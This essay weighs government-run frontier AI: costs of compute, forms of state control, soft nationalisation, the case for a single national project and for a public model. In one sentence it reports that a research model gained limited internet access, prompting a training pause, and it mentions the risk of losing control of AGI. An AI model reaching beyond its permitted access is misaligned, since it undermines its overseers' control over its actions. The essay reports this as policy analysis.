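# Government-run frontier AI models: the case for them, the case against, and the risk that they shut out competitors

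## What would it mean for a government to run a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As of December 2026, private companies make nearly all of them. Some people want governments to make frontier models too, to own the companies that make them, or to be the only ones who make them. People use the word "nationalisation" for all three proposals, though they are very different.

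### What a training run needs

Developers create a model through a training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months processing a huge body of data and adjusting a set of numbers called the model weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and everyone else has to ask the holder for access. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet.

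The main ingredient is compute, or processing capacity, which depends on the number and speed of the chips and how long they run. The research group Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the totals at the end of 2025 as about 1.7 million for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide margins, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 million. The companies use the chips to answer users as well as to train models, and answering users took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A government would therefore need less compute if it only wanted to build a model than if it also wanted its citizens to use it.

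OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. A government that wants its own frontier model has to wait for supply like any other customer, unless it has the power to demand priority.

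A government would also need a large supply of electricity. OpenAI's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about what 1.5 million American homes use, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Data needs are harder to estimate because the leading companies have stopped publishing details, but Stanford HAI reports that training sets have reached tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and that training runs have lasted more than 100 days.

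Skilled staff cost less than chips but are still a large expense. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6% to energy. The balance may since have shifted towards chips. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their accounts when they went public. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in half a year.

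Developing a frontier model costs far more than its final training run. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run on the chart cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run behind GPT-4 in 2023. Before the final run, developers also pay for a long series of experiments, failed ideas and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If a government's spending followed the same pattern, a budget for the final run alone would cover between a tenth and a quarter of its research computing. A latecomer might need fewer experiments because it could copy what already works. MiniMax's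 higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are a small sample.

The full cost is much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion for 2026. A government that built a one-gigawatt data centre instead of renting would pay around $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate it.

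Universities have almost stopped producing notable models at these prices. Of the 95 that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies alone produced 87 and academic institutions alone produced one. Fifty of the 95 came from the United States and 30 from China.

### Five forms of state control

A government can be involved in running a frontier AI model to very different degrees. Arrangements differ in who owns the weights, who decides whether to release the model and to whom, and whether rival developers may continue building their own models.

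| Form | Who owns the weights | Who decides on release | May rivals continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure and contracts | The company | The company, under government influence | Yes, unless the rules themselves stop them |
| Equity stake | The company | The company; the state has a say if its shares carry a vote or veto | Yes |
| Public laboratory beside private ones | The state or a public body | The same body | Yes |
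| State-owned laboratory run by a contractor | Normally the state, under the contract | The state agency that hired the contractor | Yes, unless a law forbids it |
| Exclusive state project | The state | The state | No |

When a government relies on pressure and contracts, the company stays formally in charge, but the government can still end up making the decisions. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary channel for AI companies to give the federal government access to new models for 30 days before release. The order contains no licensing requirement, but AI executives reportedly now believe that the government expects early access, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review. The essay also describes how the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to its model Fable 5 because officials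 believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. The government did this even though Anthropic owned the weights and thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions.

An equity stake is a share in the ownership of a company, with or without voting rights. A state with a non-voting stake collects its portion of the profits but has no more formal say over a model's release than any other passive investor. A "golden share" can be a tiny holding, but it carries a veto over major decisions. A state with 51% of the votes effectively runs the company, though private investors may still own the rest.

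A public laboratory that operates alongside private ones offers what some legal scholars call a public option, meaning a publicly owned model that people can use instead of a private one, while private models stay legal and compete with it. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) surveyed the programmes of nine governments and found that the label "public AI" also covers many other arrangements. Governments may build at any of four layers (chips, data centres, models, applications), so a country can have a public data centre without a public model. Many governments buy or borrow from companies instead. In the American pilot programme for giving researchers AI resources, Amazon's cloud business supplied computing power, while OpenAI and Anthropic donated access to their models. Such a programme has a public purpose, but it doesn't give the state ownership of any model weights.

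The contractor-run laboratory is familiar from American nuclear research. The government owns the site and whatever the work produces, while an outside organisation hires and manages the scientists. The University of California ran Los Alamos this way for six decades. For AI, the attraction would be freedom to recruit and pay staff outside civil service rules. The arrangement would be awkward if the contractor were itself an AI company, because it would learn things at public expense that its competitors couldn't.

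An exclusive state project is a government programme that is the only one in its country allowed or able to train frontier models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an American version in which the US government races to build advanced AI and to take control of its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher consider both this scenario and a "Light-Touch" world, close to the present one, unacceptably dangerous. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled AI to cause human extinction, and they would prefer an international halt. They leave open, among other questions, how such a project would bring in existing AI projects at home and abroad.

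### The soft nationalisation thesis

Perhaps no government will need to go that far. That was the prediction of Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, who were writing against the idea that Washington would merge the AI companies into a new Manhattan Project. Soft nationalisation is government control of private AI companies through contracts, rules and pressure, without ownership. (Cheng and Katzke use the term more loosely and count shareholdings too.)

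Cheng and Katzke start from the fact that private American companies lead the field. They argue that advanced AI will matter for cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the balance of power between states, and that American governments have for decades treated military and technological superiority as close to non-negotiable. They therefore expect each new security concern to bring another control. They list thirteen sets of possible controls, which include permanent inspectors inside the laboratories, like those the nuclear regulator posts at reactors; government approval before a large training run; vetting of customers; security clearances and travel limits for researchers; and seats on company boards. Officials would choose whatever combination addressed their current concern.

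They sketch how this might happen. If China and Saudi Arabia began to lure researchers away with enormous salaries, the US government might restrict travel and place liaison officers in the laboratories. If China made a breakthrough in drone swarms, the US might require security clearances, put government directors on company boards and require permits to own advanced chips. In the most extreme scenario, a biotechnology start-up stumbles on a method that makes it easy to design targeted viruses. The government buys the company and bans private research into the method, but does not take over the rest of the industry.

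Cheng and Katzke give two reasons why the US government might not take over the AI companies entirely. First, they think policymakers would expect a merger to slow the work down, because it would remove the competition and variety of approaches that policymakers credit for the country's lead. Second, the companies are very large. When Cheng and Katzke wrote, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had integrated their AI laboratories into the rest of their business, so taking even the laboratory alone would provoke a huge legal and political fight. This second reason applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are separate companies, but a state that seized either would still need someone else's data centres.

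The last reason, that the levers may be enough, is the strongest. If an inspector and a permit give officials the security they want, buying the company adds little but expense. This holds only if security is the aim, because a resident inspector does not give citizens a share of AI's profits or make a model answerable to voters.

Events up to the middle of 2026 fit the prediction fairly well. A Cairo Review essay says soft nationalisation is "already underway" in the United States. It expects the government first to learn what the companies are doing, then to attach conditions to training and release, and then to draw the companies into classified work and give them priority for chips and power. A takeover would become a serious option only if all these steps failed or there were a crisis, such as a model with alarming new abilities or a Chinese breakthrough. The essay says China is further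 along in this process than the United States, but that formal nationalisation there may be more distant than many American analysts suppose. Chinese officials can already steer companies through model registration, procurement and the allocation of compute, and they have reason to fear that a takeover would drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable.

One weakness of the soft nationalisation thesis is that the term is so broad. Governments inspect and license banks and drugmakers, but few people would call those companies nationalised. If every reporting rule counts as soft nationalisation, the prediction is almost certain to come true.

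### Adding a competitor or removing competitors

Ownership is also a poor guide to whether a government will shut out private developers, which is what critics of state AI fear most. Cheng and Katzke's list of levers includes bans on training runs above a set size and a central body that allocates compute. A government could use either to force a company out of frontier development without buying any of its shares. It could also own a lab outright without displacing any private developer.

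It is more useful to distinguish state programmes that add a competitor from those that remove competitors. If the programme adds one, a customer whom the public laboratory turns away can still go to a company, and a researcher who falls out with its director can find another job in the field. They may have nowhere else to go if the programme removes competitors. Whoever controls the remaining project then decides who gets the best AI, and nobody outside has a comparable model against which to check the answers of that project's model.

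Arguments for one kind of programme don't carry over to the other. Widening access is a reason to add a public model, but not to close down anyone else's. A single site is easier to guard against spies, which is a reason to have fewer developers and counts slightly against a public option, since that creates one more site to guard. A person can consistently support the first kind of programme and oppose the second, and many disagreements about "government AI" are between people who have different kinds in mind.

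Some cases fall between the two. A state laboratory might legally be one developer among several but take so many of the available chips that others can't keep up. Sitaraman and Parek warn that governments may also entrench the dominant companies by buying AI from them, making it hard for new competitors to emerge. A reasonable test is whether a company that the people in office dislike can still lawfully train a frontier model, get chips and power for it, and sell the result.

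### Two kinds of ally

"Ally" has two meanings in this debate. Political allies are people and firms that support those in office. Allied states are foreign countries with which a government has a treaty or cooperates closely. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations reports that free-market critics accuse the Trump administration of "picking winners and losers" among companies. Those critics object to the state choosing at all. A narrower and more troubling fear is that the government will choose its political allies.

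A programme can treat domestic outsiders and foreign governments in opposite ways. Washington might share an exclusive project's model with Britain and Japan while barring every other American developer, or it might give the work to a president's supporters and give allied states nothing. The remedies also differ, because an American company can sue and its employees can vote, while a foreign government can do neither to much effect but can get a model from another country. The Cairo Review expects unpredictable American restrictions to push some governments towards Chinese open-weight models, which they can download and keep.

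## Why do some people want one national project and no rivals?

Fear of China usually motivates supporters of an exclusive state project. They expect AI to decide which country has the stronger military, and they doubt that private companies can guard such a technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that people in Silicon Valley had talked about a government project for years before the idea reached a wider public in June 2024. That month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*.

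### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *The Project*, a chapter of that essay, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by 2030.

He thought the change would resemble the American response to Covid in early 2020, when officials did little for weeks and then shut down the country and spent trillions. AI would keep improving until most leading scientists agreed that AGI was close. Around then, something would frighten officials in Washington, perhaps an AI system that helped novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs. The labs would then merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions for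 chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner suggested a joint venture between the AI labs, the cloud companies and the government, and compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not think the researchers had to become government employees, but he wanted the Senate to confirm the project's key officials. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used its experience building bombers to make the 707 airliner. A would-be competitor would still face an exclusive state project, because the leading labs would all be inside it.

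He called this a prediction, not a recommendation, but also argued that the project was the only sane option. The prediction makes the recommendation easier to accept, since nobody needs to defend something that will happen anyway. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note examining the case for centralisation, disputes the prediction. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly, and a government that wants to be heavily involved can use contracts instead.

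The political part of the forecast has done badly so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's predictions as of 21 May 2026 and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, had some support or were on track. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Dubach considers this verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later.

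### The Commission's recommendation

The idea gained official backing in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of its 2024 annual report, the Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability".

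The Commission also recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and the funding to go with it, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It further recommended that the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX Rating", so that the project "receives national priority". DX is the highest priority rating in the American system for allocating defence supplies, and suppliers must put DX-rated orders ahead of orders with a lower rating or none.

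The recommendation refers to the Manhattan Project but does not call for merging the labs or banning private ones, and it leaves open how the programme would work. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Tong, Reuters) reports that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left this to the executive branch. Such a programme could still hurt developers outside it, because advanced chips are scarce and a company without a DX rating would have to wait behind the companies that had one.

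The recommendation caused a stir among AI policy researchers. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter piece from that week, describes their phones all lighting up at once and calls the Commission well respected in Washington. But Dubach found that by May 2026 the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind DX ratings, for any such project. Other Commission ideas have become law. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken traced the BIOSECURE Act, a biotechnology bill, to the Commission, and a version of it became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act.

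The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since been quieter about AGI. None of the ten recommendations it ranked as most important in its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) openly repeats the call. But one of the ten, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission dropped the idea or moved it into a classified annex. The Commission does ask in the same report for a government-owned, contractor-run facility to make drones.

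The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI that the US government has announced. The White House (2025) launched it with an executive order that calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its purpose is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which is very different from racing to AGI, and private labs have kept competing since the launch.

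### Keeping the weights from a hostile state

Some people want a single national project for security reasons. A spy who steals a model's weights gets, for almost nothing, what the developer spent a fortune to build. China has strong reasons to try, and a company can't hold off a major power's intelligence services on its own. Aschenbrenner thinks adequate protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work inside rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical defence of the data centres. Only a government can provide all of this, and he thinks security is in some sense enough by itself to justify the project.

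*America's Superintelligence Project* contains an even bleaker assessment, that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab already. Aschenbrenner predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, as Axios (2024) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. That period ended in June 2026. It is hard to say whether he was right, because China would have no reason to announce a successful theft, and the lab might not know about it.

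If the labs are this vulnerable, they need the government's help, but that doesn't mean there should be only one lab. Forethought points out that the government could provide strong security to several developers, or require them to pay for it themselves. Companies might well accept the cost, given how much money is at stake. Research could also make good security cheaper.

A single project has fewer security systems that could fail. But other weak points increase with the number of people and buildings, so a project much bigger than the separate labs combined might be easier to break into. A spy who got inside would also find everything in one place. China would probably attack such a valuable target harder and sooner, perhaps before the project's defences were ready.

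Forethought concludes that centralisation may do more to stop the general spread of dangerous AI than to stop theft by China, which is the threat that supporters talk about most. Weaker states and terrorist groups have limited means, so a single well-guarded project would probably keep the model weights away from most of them. China has far greater means, and the project would give it a stronger motive to steal the weights.

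Supporters can reply that good security depends on scarce people and places. The government has a limited number of experienced counterintelligence officers, and guarding four labs to the highest standard would take more of them than guarding one. Forethought, which thinks the government could secure several projects, concedes that its researchers are not experts on this. But *America's Superintelligence Project* also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure, so supporters can't infer from the companies' poor security that the government's would be good.

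### Ending the race between domestic labs

A second worry is that competition makes the labs careless. Suppose one lab sees warning signs in a new model and wants three more months to investigate. If it waits, a competitor may release first and take its customers. Even if every lab wants to slow down, each may keep going because it can't be sure the others would slow down too. A single project would have no domestic competitors, and if it were a year ahead of China, it could use some of that year to work on safety.

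Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could achieve the same thing. He expects a period in which AI systems do AI research themselves and the situation changes every week, forcing officials to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous evidence. He compares this to fighting a war, and thinks slow bureaucratic rules would arrive too late. He isn't confident that a government project would cope either, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

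Forethought answers that competition can improve safety as well as harm it. Labs have a reason to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If customers want safe products and can recognise them, labs also have a reason to build them. Without competitors, these incentives would weaken or disappear, while some of the racing might continue between teams inside the project.

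In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). No rule obliged Anthropic or Google to stop at the same time. A private lab can therefore pause while its competitors are close behind, so the simplest version of the argument for a single project is wrong.

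The pauses do not refute the more careful version of the argument. Together they lasted less than a month, and the September one followed an incident that OpenAI could hardly ignore. Aschenbrenner doubts that a company would delay for three months because some measurements look ambiguous, at a time when China may be catching up. Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 shows that a company would make that choice.

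It is also unclear that a government would use its lead to spend time on safety. The Commission wanted a programme "dedicated to racing", and its members did not seem to see the lead that way. When Axios asked about the risk of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, was more concerned that the United States might be "complacent and asleep at the switch". Forethought argues that if a president has justified the project as a way to beat China, ordering a pause later becomes harder, however large the lead.

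A single project would also let one group of leaders decide how much caution was enough, with no competing lab to embarrass them by doing better.

### Lengthening the lead over China

The last argument is about compute. American labs split the country's chips among themselves and repeat much of each other's work. If they pooled the chips, they could train a larger model sooner, and the United States would pull further ahead.

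Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, or three and a half times what OpenAI had alone. OpenAI's power use had roughly tripled each year, and its compute probably grew faster still because newer chips do more with the same electricity. On these rough figures, pooling the five companies' chips would have given OpenAI about one year of growth, and it could happen only once. A year would still matter a great deal to Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lead of months could decide a war. The gain would be larger if the project also took the chips used to answer users' questions, but then millions of people would lose a service they rely on.

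Forethought accepts that a larger lead could make the race with China less intense, since a country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. But it doubts that centralisation would widen the American lead. China might respond by merging its own labs, and might do so faster than the US. A single American project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might also try to hold the project back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips.

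Kuiken would presumably reply that China is moving quickly whatever the United States does. He told Axios that Americans should expect China's progress to surprise them at any time. If he is right, China is already doing most of what it could, so an American project would provoke less of a response than Forethought fears. This is one of the main disagreements in the debate, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership has good evidence about it.

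The United States could also lengthen its lead without merging its labs. In 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed that American companies rent China access to the most advanced chips over the internet instead of selling them, and that exported chips carry tracking technology. But export controls had loosened by May 2026, according to Dubach, so a government that wanted a longer lead was not using the easier methods available.

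Talent is another problem, which the economist Tyler Cowen raised in 2026. The researchers Aschenbrenner wants to put under constant surveillance at a remote site are among the most sought-after employees in the world, and many are foreign citizens, who can't normally get an American security clearance. Some would refuse to join, and with no other frontier lab in the country, they might leave the field or go abroad. Aschenbrenner replies that it would be their duty to serve and that he needs only a few hundred people. He also expects AI systems to take over most of the research soon afterwards. But patriotism may persuade fewer people in peacetime than in a war, and the project would need its researchers most at the beginning, before AI could replace them.

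### The danger of sabotage

A rival state that can't steal a superintelligence project's work or keep up with it might decide to wreck it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

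A rival has two reasons to attack. The country that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate every other country, or it may lose control of the system and everyone may die. Either way, a rival that waits until the work is finished may be too late. It could start with spying, then use cyberattacks to covertly spoil training runs, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would undermine the stability it was supposed to bring, because the plan depends on other powers letting it happen.

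Supporters reply, fairly convincingly, that a rival would fear the superintelligence and not its owner. A private lab close to building one would give China the same reasons to attack and would have fewer guards. China may also be unwilling to bomb data centres in the United States, because that would risk war with a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner expects sabotage attempts, and protection against them is one of his reasons for wanting government involvement. He also wants to offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects.

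An exclusive project has two disadvantages that private labs don't. It shows a national ambition that a rival government can't easily ignore, and if all the work is on one giant site, a single attack could stop it. The government could spread the project over many sites, but it would lose some of the security advantages that were a reason to centralise.

### Whether these aims need ownership

None of the main supporters thinks the government has to buy the labs. Aschenbrenner expects something like defence contracting, and Kuiken also wants contracts. Their plans do require the government to have the power to give the labs orders, and events in 2026 show how much of that power the US government already has.

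The US government already has quite a lot of power over AI models it doesn't own. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts how two of the most capable American models, both privately owned, were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the government. As the title suggests, Rasser complains that the government lacks good options between shutting models down and doing nothing.

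A second, less clear case came in early December, when The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which protects the government's most sensitive networks and spies on foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to Digg's summary of the report, the agency also wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate with it. Each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both had told the government before the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

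Supporters of a national project can fairly point out that a company may refuse an agency's request, whereas in an exclusive project the government could have ordered the researchers to stop. But the government learned of the weaknesses without owning either company, and a binding rule on dangerous research would also have let it give an order. Two labs made such discoveries separately, which helps both sides of the argument. It suggests that dangerous knowledge is harder to contain when there are several labs, and also that a lab in another country may find the same things even if every American lab stops.

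Most of what supporters want seems possible without an exclusive project. The government can impose security standards on several labs. It can also slow a race between them, and Forethought suggests that labs could be required to get a central body's approval for any training run expected to produce a much more capable model. Pooling compute is harder without a single project, because someone has to take chips from one lab and give them to another. But even a project that pools compute need not do everything. Forethought describes a version that would do only safety tests and the first and largest stage of training, then share models close to the frontier with private companies to adapt and sell.

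Aschenbrenner also argues that the government should be in command. He thinks that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders are a better check than a corporate board. Forethought worries more about the people in charge of the single project. Its best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. It could change its mind if, for example, there were evidence that the government can secure one project but not several.

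## Why do others want a public model alongside private ones?

Supporters of a public option also fear concentrated power, but they worry about a few technology companies holding it. They want the government to offer an alternative for people who distrust those companies or can't afford their models.

### Three versions of the idea

In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (June 2023), Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at the Harvard Kennedy School, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call for a federal programme to develop language models that anyone can reuse. Experts inside government agencies would guide the work, and small businesses, nonprofits and individual entrepreneurs could build products on the models. Schneier and Sanders think the government can afford this because it could leave chips, data centres and most consumer products to the private sector. In another essay, *Public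 AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier wants a "transparent and accountable agency" to run the service, which he compares to public roads and the postal system.

*Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (March 2026), by Schneier and Sanders, proposes that universities and public agencies build a public model for Canada, without taking over any company. It cites the precedent of Apertus, a Swiss public model that Schneier and Sanders consider a year or two behind the leading companies' models but good enough for most purposes. A later piece on Schneier's blog, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), goes further and proposes turning both companies into government agencies.

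In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, published a more ambitious plan, Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI*. It proposes that the government build more data centres, train and run models on its own computers, organise public data for training, and hire many AI specialists as public employees. The main users would be government agencies and researchers working on public problems. Sitaraman and Pascal accept that the model might not be sold to businesses at all.

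They argue mainly that a government that buys all its AI from one or two companies would be too dependent on them, since a supplier could raise its prices or refuse to serve a government whose policies it dislikes. They compare this to Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine has relied on in its war with Russia, and ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a major conflict. They also consider AI safety research a public good that companies underfund, and think the government needs its own advanced models to do that research well.

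Sitaraman and Pascal would combine the public model with rules like those for public utilities. American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, because a railway that owned a coal company could overcharge rival coal companies for transport. Sitaraman and Pascal would put similar barriers between chip makers, cloud companies and model developers, and require each to serve all customers on equal terms.

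Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, brought the idea to a much larger audience on 31 May 2026 in *There's something else we should be worrying about* (the headline in a paper that reprinted the column). He was tentative: "Perhaps there should be at least one frontier-level model under direct public control." He doesn't say who would run it. At a minimum, he wants the government to buy compute and make it affordable for universities and public agencies, because Goldman Sachs can pay for enormous amounts and public universities can't. He also wants the government to promise to buy solutions to public problems, such as drugs for rare diseases, and to pay for the data sets that researchers need. He suggests an AI system that helps people do their taxes and find government services.

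Klein wants a public model at the frontier, while Schneier and Sanders would accept a much less capable one. Many of the objections to a public option are much stronger against Klein's version than against theirs.

### How a public model would put pressure on companies

Schneier expects public models to set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or beat. Suppose a hospital pays a company $100,000 a year for a model that summarises patient records, and a public model can do the same work for $60,000. The company then has to cut its price or offer something better. The public model's quality also becomes the minimum that paying customers will accept.

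Read's *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?* compares such public options to the US Postal Service, which competes with UPS and FedEx. Neither company has to copy the post office, but a customer who finds the private carriers too expensive can send the parcel by post.

Openness would have a similar effect, though probably a weaker one. A public agency could publish its training data and test results and let outside researchers study the model's internal workings. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies reveal very little about how they build their models, which makes it hard for outsiders to evaluate them. A hospital that could inspect the public model might ask its private supplier for the same information. But most customers care more about price and performance, and few would switch for openness alone.

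A public model can help even if few people use it. Vincent and colleagues give the example of an industry that processes medical text and comes to rely on one company's model. If the company changes its policies, the whole industry is in trouble unless it has a public model to fall back on. A public model also gives the government more bargaining power. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that companies will bid lower and deliver on time if they know that an agency could do the work itself. That would save taxpayers money, but a hospital would gain little if only the government could use the public model.

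### When the pressure fails

None of this happens unless the public model is good enough. Vincent and colleagues warn that it may become irrelevant if it can't compete with private models. They think a weak model could still teach officials about AI and give scientists something to study, but companies could safely ignore it.

Companies already offer capable models free or cheaply, so a public chatbot would save most casual users very little. Open-weight models put further pressure on prices, because any hosting company can run them and compete for customers. A public model would therefore have the most effect on the price of heavy, paid use, and only if it were better or cheaper than the open-weight models already available.

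Access also has to be equal, which is difficult if the service is popular. Compute is scarce, and a cheap public model may get more requests than it can answer, so someone has to decide who waits. Schneier wants the public to help settle this and other questions, including who may use the model for sensitive work such as policing and medicine. An agency that makes these decisions can favor its friends. For example, a hospital in a state that supports the president might get fast service while a hospital elsewhere waits and keeps paying whatever private companies charge.

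The equal-terms rule that Sitaraman and Pascal want for companies could also apply to the public model. Another possible remedy is to give everyone a simpler service at busy times rather than turn some people away. Vincent and colleagues mention something like this, but as an engineering problem that researchers still have to solve.

Finally, companies have to stay free to compete, because competition puts pressure on the public model as well as on them. If the government gave its own model first claim on chips, or required every school to use it, the model could get worse without losing users. The post office is an awkward comparison because, although it competes with UPS and FedEx for parcels, federal law gives it a near-monopoly on ordinary letters.

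### Speed, cost and political control

Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied to Klein's column within a week. In *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 7 June 2026), he argues that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. The US tax agency recently needed billions of dollars to update computer systems that still used a programming language private firms have almost abandoned. Healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website, failed badly at its launch despite years of preparation.

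Sitaraman and Pascal had already used Healthcare.gov to argue the opposite. They blame the government's habit of hiring outside firms for technical work, and think a government with more experts of its own would do better. They have a point, since contractors built most of the site. But officials were supposed to supervise those contractors, and an agency that struggles to supervise work on a website will find it hard to build a frontier model.

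Klein's proposal would fail if the government were slow, because a model that arrives two years late isn't at the frontier. Speed matters less to Schneier and Sanders, who concede that a public model might be worse than private ones and improve more slowly, and think broader access would be worth it. But a model that is far behind would compete only with the companies' older, cheaper products, so it wouldn't lower the price of their best ones.

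Nighohossian also expects a public model to be very expensive. The government would have to buy scarce chips and hire engineers at salaries bid up by some of the richest companies in history. Politicians would fight over where to put the data centres, and might insist on union labour or American-made equipment.

The sums Washington has discussed are small by comparison. Schneier and Sanders cite a 2023 recommendation, from a task force that Congress created, to spend $2.6 billion on computing and data for researchers. Sitaraman and Pascal cite a $455 million budget request for an AI programme at the Department of Energy, and doubt that it is enough. In the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic took a little over four days to spend $455 million on compute and infrastructure for its customers and research.

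Sitaraman and Pascal reply that the government would save money because it wouldn't have to pay profits to shareholders. This saving exists only if the companies make profits. If a company sells access at a loss to win customers, a public agency could match its price only with a subsidy.

Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, the government could rent data centres, which would avoid the fights over where to build them and make the plan cheaper to start. But the government would probably have to rent from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle, and would then depend on the companies whose power worries Schneier and Sanders. Sitaraman and Pascal's version would be more independent, but the government would have to pay for the buildings and chips.

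The most serious objection is political, because someone has to decide which sources a model should trust and what values it should follow. Nighohossian expects those choices to depend on who is in power, so one administration might favour the Wall Street Journal and the next the New York Times. He thinks the first year of Donald Trump's second term showed how much influence a president can have across the government, and he sees no reason why a public model would be exempt.

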